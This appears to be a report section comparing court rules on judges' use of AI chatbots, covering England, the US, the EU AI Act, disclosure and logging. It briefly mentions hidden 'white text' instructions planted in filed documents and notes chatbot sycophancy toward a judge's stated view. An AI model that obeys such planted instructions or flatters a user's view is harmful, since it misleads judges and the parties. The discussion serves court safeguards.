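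## What courts require judges to check and disclose

Courts have mostly responded to the risk of wrong AI advice by telling judges to check it. In nearly all of their rules, they also tell judges not to delegate the decision itself. The rules differ more on which tools judges may use, for what purposes, and whether judges must tell the parties that they used AI.

### England and the US federal courts

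Two documents apply together in England and Wales. The first is the guidance for judges. EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces the version of 31 October 2025. The guidance requires judges to check the accuracy of any information from an AI tool before they rely on it, and they "must always read the underlying documents". The second duty is unusual because most rules concentrate on false statements, whereas a judge who has read the documents can also notice what a summary left out.

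The guidance also warns of *white text*, instructions that a party hides in a document by making the letters the same colour as the page, which a computer can still read. A judge who reads the document won't see this text, but will know better what a fair summary should contain.

The second document is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October 2026 by Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI. He is the appeal judge who had earlier acknowledged using ChatGPT for a paragraph of a judgment. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the responsible judge must now review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off. Scottish Legal News' *England* adds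 that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Switching off web access helps protect confidential data, but it also stops the tool from looking up the law online. Unless someone connects the tool to a legal database, it will be better at summarising than at research.

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance to its judges and staff on 31 July 2025, a month after Judge Neals's faulty ruling and eleven days after Judge Wingate's. According to a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) to Senator Grassley, the guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases. It recommends that they independently verify all AI output, take extreme care with novel legal questions, and consider whether to disclose their use of AI and to whom. MeriTalk's *Federal Courts Launch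 AI Task Force to Draft New Guidance* describes the guidance as voluntary.

The guidance is not public, and according to FedScoop, the judiciary declined to share a copy. A losing party therefore can't check whether a judge followed it. Such guidance doesn't have to be secret. Ireland's Judicial Council has put its own guidelines for judges on its website, as Irish Legal News' *Irish judges told they can use AI for some tasks* notes.

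Nothing had replaced the federal guidance by September 2026. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says that a 24-member task force has identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations. Its chair, appeals judge Sidney Thomas, expected more within a year. In the meantime, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, Judge Rodriguez told Law360 (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026).

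### New York and California

New York's rules are more detailed and apply to every judge and employee of the state courts. The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lets them use only products on an approved list, and only after a training course. The list includes Microsoft's Copilot Chat, hosted within the court system's own account, and the free version of ChatGPT. Users must thoroughly review whatever they produce with AI. They may not upload a document filed in any court to ChatGPT, even if the document is public, because a court might later seal the case.

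The policy also warns that general-purpose AI programs are unsuitable for legal research and legal writing, but the warning appears in the explanatory part, not in the list of mandatory requirements. A New York judge who asked ChatGPT which section governs bail would be ignoring advice, but might not be breaking a rule if they reviewed the answer properly. The upload restriction also complicates one remedy for sycophancy, which is to give the chatbot both lawyers' submissions with neutral labels. A judge could do this with Copilot Chat but not with ChatGPT.

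The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) requires any court that doesn't prohibit generative AI to adopt a policy that includes certain mandatory duties. The policy must cover staff, but it must cover judges only for tasks outside their role of deciding cases. A separate standard applies when judges decide cases, and it uses "should" where the rule uses "must". Under that standard, judges should take reasonable steps to verify AI material, including material that others prepared for them, and "should consider whether to disclose" AI use in content for the public.

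The mandatory rule has a stricter disclosure requirement but applies to very few works. It requires a notice only if the final version of a work "consists entirely of generative AI outputs", so someone who rewrites a single sentence of the output apparently does not have to disclose using AI.

The task force behind these rules explained why it left judges so much discretion in a report included with the Information Technology Advisory Committee's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025). Six of the 19 comments it received asked for a complete ban on AI in adjudicative tasks such as writing opinions. One suggested forbidding AI in any task that may affect the substance of a decision. The task force replied that this would rule out established legal research tools and even some grammar checkers. It also rejected a list of acceptable tools and uses, because the same tool can fix the grammar of one paragraph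 or write most of a document, and the list would soon be out of date.

It thought California's code of judicial ethics probably already prohibits judges from having AI decide issues or write opinions for them. But it found the code less clear on using AI to research and outline arguments, and judges are most likely to need an answer about those uses.

### How other courts compare

Illinois and New South Wales take nearly opposite approaches to judges' use of AI. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, allows judges and lawyers to use AI if they comply with existing legal and ethical duties. The Supreme Court of New South Wales's November 2024 guidelines bar its judges from using generative AI to analyse evidence, formulate reasons or even proofread a draft judgment. Canada's Federal Court promised in 2023 not to use AI in its judgments and orders without first consulting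 the public.

Two of the more recent sets of rules require courts to record AI use. Resolution 615, which Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) adopted in March 2025, lets judges choose whether to mention generative AI in a ruling, but requires the court's internal system to automatically record its use in drafting. In India, the High Court of Kerala's July 2025 policy requires the state's trial courts to record each use of AI and how a person verified the result.

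Colombia's judicial administration issued guidelines on AI in December 2024, after the Constitutional Court ordered it to in ruling T-323. Pakistan's Supreme Court set out its position in an April 2025 ruling. UNESCO invited comments on draft guidelines in August 2024 and published the final version in December 2025. In February 2026, the Philippine Supreme Court issued a framework that, according to the Daily Tribune (2026), allows AI to assist judges' reasoning but not to replace their judgment.

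| Rules | Permitted | Banned or discouraged | Verification | Judicial disclosure | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, 2025 | Use and experiments, with locally approved tools | Delegating core functions | Independently verify all output | Consider it | Nobody named, and districts set their own policies |
| California, 2025 | Left largely to the judge | Private data in public tools | Reasonable steps, including for others' drafts | Consider it | Ethics bodies, for work on cases |
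| New York, 2025 | Listed tools, after training | Delegating decisions, filings in public tools | Thorough review | No duty to tell the parties | Court administration and conduct rules |
| Illinois, 2025 | Any lawful and ethical use | Compromising confidential data | Thorough review | No specific duty | Existing conduct rules |
| England and Wales, 2025–26 | Approved tools, with summarising and administration suggested | Determining outcomes, weighing evidence | Verify every output and read the documents | No general duty | Steering group for tools, judges accountable for output |
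| Canada's Federal Court, 2023 | Internal support | Judgments and orders, without consultation | Human check of output | Public consultation first | The court itself |
| New South Wales, 2024 | Background research, with care | Evidence, reasons, proofreading | Check research | No general duty | The court itself |
| Colombia, T-323 and 2024 guidelines | Administration, summaries, text correction | Replacing the judge's reasoning | Check that information is real and suitable | Tell the parties what was used, where and why | Judicial administration, and higher courts on review |
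| Brazil, 2025 | Supervised research and drafting | Autonomous decisions | Review by the judge | Optional in the ruling, with an automatic internal record | The CNJ and each court, through audits |
| Kerala, 2025 | Approved tools for support work | Findings, relief, orders, judgments | Human check, with a record | Internal record | High Court, through discipline |
| Pakistan, 2025 | Support for judges | Replacing judicial decisions | Verify references | Left to later guidelines | Higher courts, case by case |
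| UNESCO, 2025 | Assistance to judges | Replacing judges | Check accuracy | Recommended | Nobody, since the guidelines are voluntary |

Courts everywhere require or recommend that judges verify AI output, but they seldom state a consequence for failing to do so. Kerala's policy is an exception, as it mentions disciplinary action.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies some judicial tools as *high-risk*, which places extra duties on the companies that supply them and the organisations that use them. Annex III lists systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. The category excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments.

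Article 6 also exempts a system that poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs a preparatory task or improves work that a person has already completed. A tool that only polishes a finished ruling would probably be exempt, but one that advises on bail would not. Summaries are harder to classify because they are preparatory in the ordinary sense but can still affect the result.

The word "intended" is hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots, because a system's intended purpose under the Act depends mainly on what its supplier says it is for. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT specifically for deciding cases, so one judge's informal use may not make it a high-risk system. A court that officially adopted a chatbot for legal research might change its intended purpose, and could then take on the supplier's duties under Article 25. The Act might therefore impose more duties on a court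 that organises and supervises AI use than on one that ignores what its judges do.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names. The provision is unusual because it addresses a fault in the reader as well as faults in the system. But it requires only that awareness be possible, and a judge who knows a lot about automation bias can still miss an error. The Act doesn't require courts to measure how many errors their judges catch.

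Other articles may have more practical effect. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. These organisations must also keep the logs for at least six months and tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. For high-risk tools, EU law would therefore partly settle whether judicial use must be disclosed.

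These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 on 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. European judges have also been working on advice of their own. The CCJE's *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026) gathers national answers for an opinion on AI in judicial decision-making. (The CCJE is the Council of Europe's advisory body of judges.)

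### Should judges tell the parties?

Parties normally get a chance to respond to anything that might count against them. In the Dutch solar panel case, the parties learned from the ruling that the judge had used ChatGPT to estimate the panels' lifespan, so they could challenge the estimate only by appealing.

Disclosure may not be enough. California's task force points out that the state's ethics code prohibits judges from considering facts not properly before them. A judge there who took a disputed fact from a chatbot might break this rule even if the judge disclosed it.

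Openness also helps other people to find errors, as the Colombian Constitutional Court did in the exchange that Judge Padilla had printed.

The main argument against making judges disclose their questions to a chatbot is that deliberation should stay private. Chubut's highest court relied on this argument when it restored the Esquel conviction. If the parties could read every question, judges might avoid asking tentative ones. For instance, they might stop asking for the best case against their provisional view, which is one of the better uses of a chatbot, because the losing side could quote it on appeal.

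Judges don't disclose their law clerks' memos either, and the comparison between clerks and chatbots works reasonably well when a chatbot finds a case and the judge then reads it. It works less well when the judge adopts the chatbot's reasoning. A judge selects and trains a clerk, and can ask the clerk to explain a conclusion. Posner and Saran's tests of GPT-4o suggest that a chatbot's explanation may reveal little about where its answer came from. A popular model could also give the same wrong answer in hundreds of courts, while a clerk's blind spot affects one judge's cases.

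A third concern is that judges will treat disclosure as a substitute for checking. An older experiment gives this some support. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. A judge might similarly feel that by mentioning AI use in a sentence, they have warned everyone. But judges, unlike these advisers, don't normally gain money from being wrong, so the experiment shows only that disclosure can make people less careful in some settings.

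Disclosing AI use also tends to make people trust the discloser less, as Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in 13 experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma*. The experiments were mainly set in education and business, so the size of the effect on trust in courts is unknown. But the finding suggests why a judge who only has to "consider" disclosure might decide against it. Trust fell further, however, when someone else exposed the AI use, as happened to Neals and Wingate.

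A notice that AI "assisted" with a ruling would have this drawback and give the parties almost nothing to check. Judge McNall's statement in *Evans* was more useful because he named the tool, the task and the checks he had made. For a legal question, a reader would also need to see the prompt, since its wording can change the answer.

It seems sensible for disclosure to depend on how the judge used the chatbot. If it supplies a fact or an argument that neither side has raised, the judge should put it to the parties before ruling, as if it had come from the judge's own reading. The judge need not mention grammar corrections. For uses in between, such as summaries and drafts, a confidential record would preserve evidence of what the chatbot contributed without revealing all of the judge's deliberations to the parties.

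### Which rules would have helped

The faulty rulings allow a rough test of each type of rule. Every column of the table except the last assumes that people obey the rule.

| Type of rule | What it could have prevented | What it could have revealed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI in chambers | The errors in New Jersey, Mississippi, Brazil and Esquel | Nothing | Neals already had a ban |
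| Approved tools | Wingate's clerk using Perplexity | Nothing | An approved tool can still be wrong |
| Duty to verify | Most of the errors in all five rulings | Nothing, unless someone records the check | Chambers can skip it |
| Duty to disclose | Little directly | Whether the Esquel judge asked for an argument or an edit | Judges can't disclose what staff conceal |
| Logging | Little directly | The questions, answers and sequence of events | It misses private accounts |

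The New Jersey intern broke two bans on AI, one from the judge and one from the law school. A ban in chambers would not have helped the wife in the Georgia divorce case either, because the false citations probably came from the other side's lawyer. Pemberton (2026), in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, a report on a panel of three judges, favours practical safeguards in chambers over blanket bans. Everlaw, which published the report, has an interest in that conclusion because it sells AI tools to lawyers, but Neals's experience supports the conclusion.

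A narrower ban has to distinguish making judicial decisions from supporting them. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* recommends that the Australian state prohibit AI for judicial decision-making but allow "supportive uses". This principle is reasonable, but it would permit an AI summary that omits the evidence on which the decision depends.

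New York's list of approved AI tools would have excluded Perplexity, which Wingate's clerk used, but would have allowed Neals's intern to use ChatGPT after training. Under the policy, approval means that a product is technologically safe, not necessarily that it is suitable for a particular task. Such lists mainly protect confidential data. They could do more for accuracy if courts tested each product on the questions judges ask and published its error rate.

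Comparing the drafts with the cited cases and the court file would have caught most of the errors in the five rulings. But the chambers in New Jersey and Mississippi already had a review process, and Chubut already had a rule that required checking, so another general duty to verify would probably have changed little.

A rule is more likely to work if it leaves evidence that the check was done. Wingate's new requirement to print and attach every cited case does this, though it wouldn't reveal invented facts. Schlegel (2025), in *AI in Chambers*, tells judges that "every citation must be checked, and every conclusion must be ours". A second person can open the cases to confirm that the citations were checked, but nobody can easily confirm that the conclusions are the judge's own, which is the requirement that addresses borrowed reasoning.

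California's standard closes one gap by covering material that others prepare for the judge. This probably includes an intern's draft and might include a lawyer's proposed order, as in Georgia.

Neals did not know his intern had used ChatGPT, so requiring him to disclose AI use would have achieved nothing unless staff also had to tell him. In Esquel, the appeal judges would have learned from a proper disclosure what the judge had asked the chatbot to do. In Colombia, disclosure exposed an error that Padilla's own check had missed, but it did not stop him from issuing the ruling with that error.

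A log of a judge's chatbot use could show what readers can't see in a polished ruling, such as whether the judge asked neutrally or asked for reasons to detain someone, and whether the judge recorded a provisional view before requesting a decision. Traceability is one of the aims of the Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI in courts. The Pakistani trial shows that large-scale logging is feasible.

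Logs help only if someone reads them. Suppose that 3% of the AI answers judges use contain a serious uncorrected error. An auditor who compared 200 randomly chosen answers with the case files and final rulings would expect to find about six such errors, with less than one chance in 400 of finding none (0.97^200). This would be modest work for a national court system, and it would also find errors that no party had appealed.

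But a government or court president could use a log of a judge's questions to pressure the judge, and a litigant could search it for an embarrassing remark. Access would have to be limited, perhaps to independent auditors who report overall error rates without naming judges. The log would also miss questions that an intern asks through a private ChatGPT account.

### What the rules leave out

The English, New York and Californian texts focus mainly on false information, bias and confidentiality. None of them warns judges that a chatbot may agree with whatever view they reveal. The English guidance comes closest, noting that the quality of an answer depends partly on the prompt. It also suggests that AI tools may be best for "obtaining non-definitive confirmation of something", which is risky advice if the judge tells the chatbot what to confirm.

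The three texts cover anchoring even less. They neither require nor recommend that judges record a provisional view before consulting a chatbot, or compare that view with their final decision.

Voluntary guides go somewhat further. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon and colleagues, 2025) offers US judges guidelines that warn about over-reliance and automation bias, as Schlegel notes. Such a warning is easy to add to a rule, but requiring judges to remove their own opinion from a prompt, or to ask again with the parties' order reversed, would take more time.

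### Do judges follow the rules?

There is very little direct evidence about whether judges check chatbots' answers. Most of what is known concerns whether courts have adopted policies, which is much easier to observe.

In December 2025, four months after the federal judiciary circulated its interim guidance, about a quarter of the judges Jaitley and colleagues surveyed still had no official AI policy in chambers. The guidance only encourages courts to consider defining which tasks AI may be used for, so these judges did not breach it. The result suggests that the voluntary guidance had limited effect in its first few months.

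California courts that did not ban AI completely had until 15 December 2025 to adopt a policy on its use. The state has 65 courts and about 1,800 judges, according to the law firm Walsworth (2025), which reported that month that no court had a complete ban. By that account, all 65 needed a policy. Santa Barbara Superior Court's policy (2025) applies to judges only "for any task outside their adjudicative role", as the state rule allows. A court can therefore comply without adopting any local rule on how its judges use AI to decide cases.

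The rules are hard to keep track of, as New York's training requirement shows. In June 2026, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that the centre was not aware of any state that specifically required AI training for judges, although New York's policy had required it since October 2025. The number of New York judges who have completed the course is unknown. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* calls it an open question how courts will enforce existing ethical duties when AI is involved.

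Other courts have prohibited delegation without explaining how anyone would detect it. The D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First* reports that the local courts in Washington, D.C., forbid users to delegate decisions to any AI tool. A judge who asked a chatbot how to decide a case, agreed with its answer and wrote the ruling in his or her own words would leave no visible sign of having used it. The Esquel case, probably the best-documented breach of a judicial AI rule, was discovered only by accident.

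England may soon be able to provide better evidence. Its judiciary has piloted AI tools for summarising, building chronologies and analysing documents. Rose reports that the pilots tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. Press accounts of the position statement give no figures. If the judiciary published the error rates and the share of errors judges caught, other courts could assess whether a duty to review AI output protects the parties or mainly assigns responsibility to the judge.
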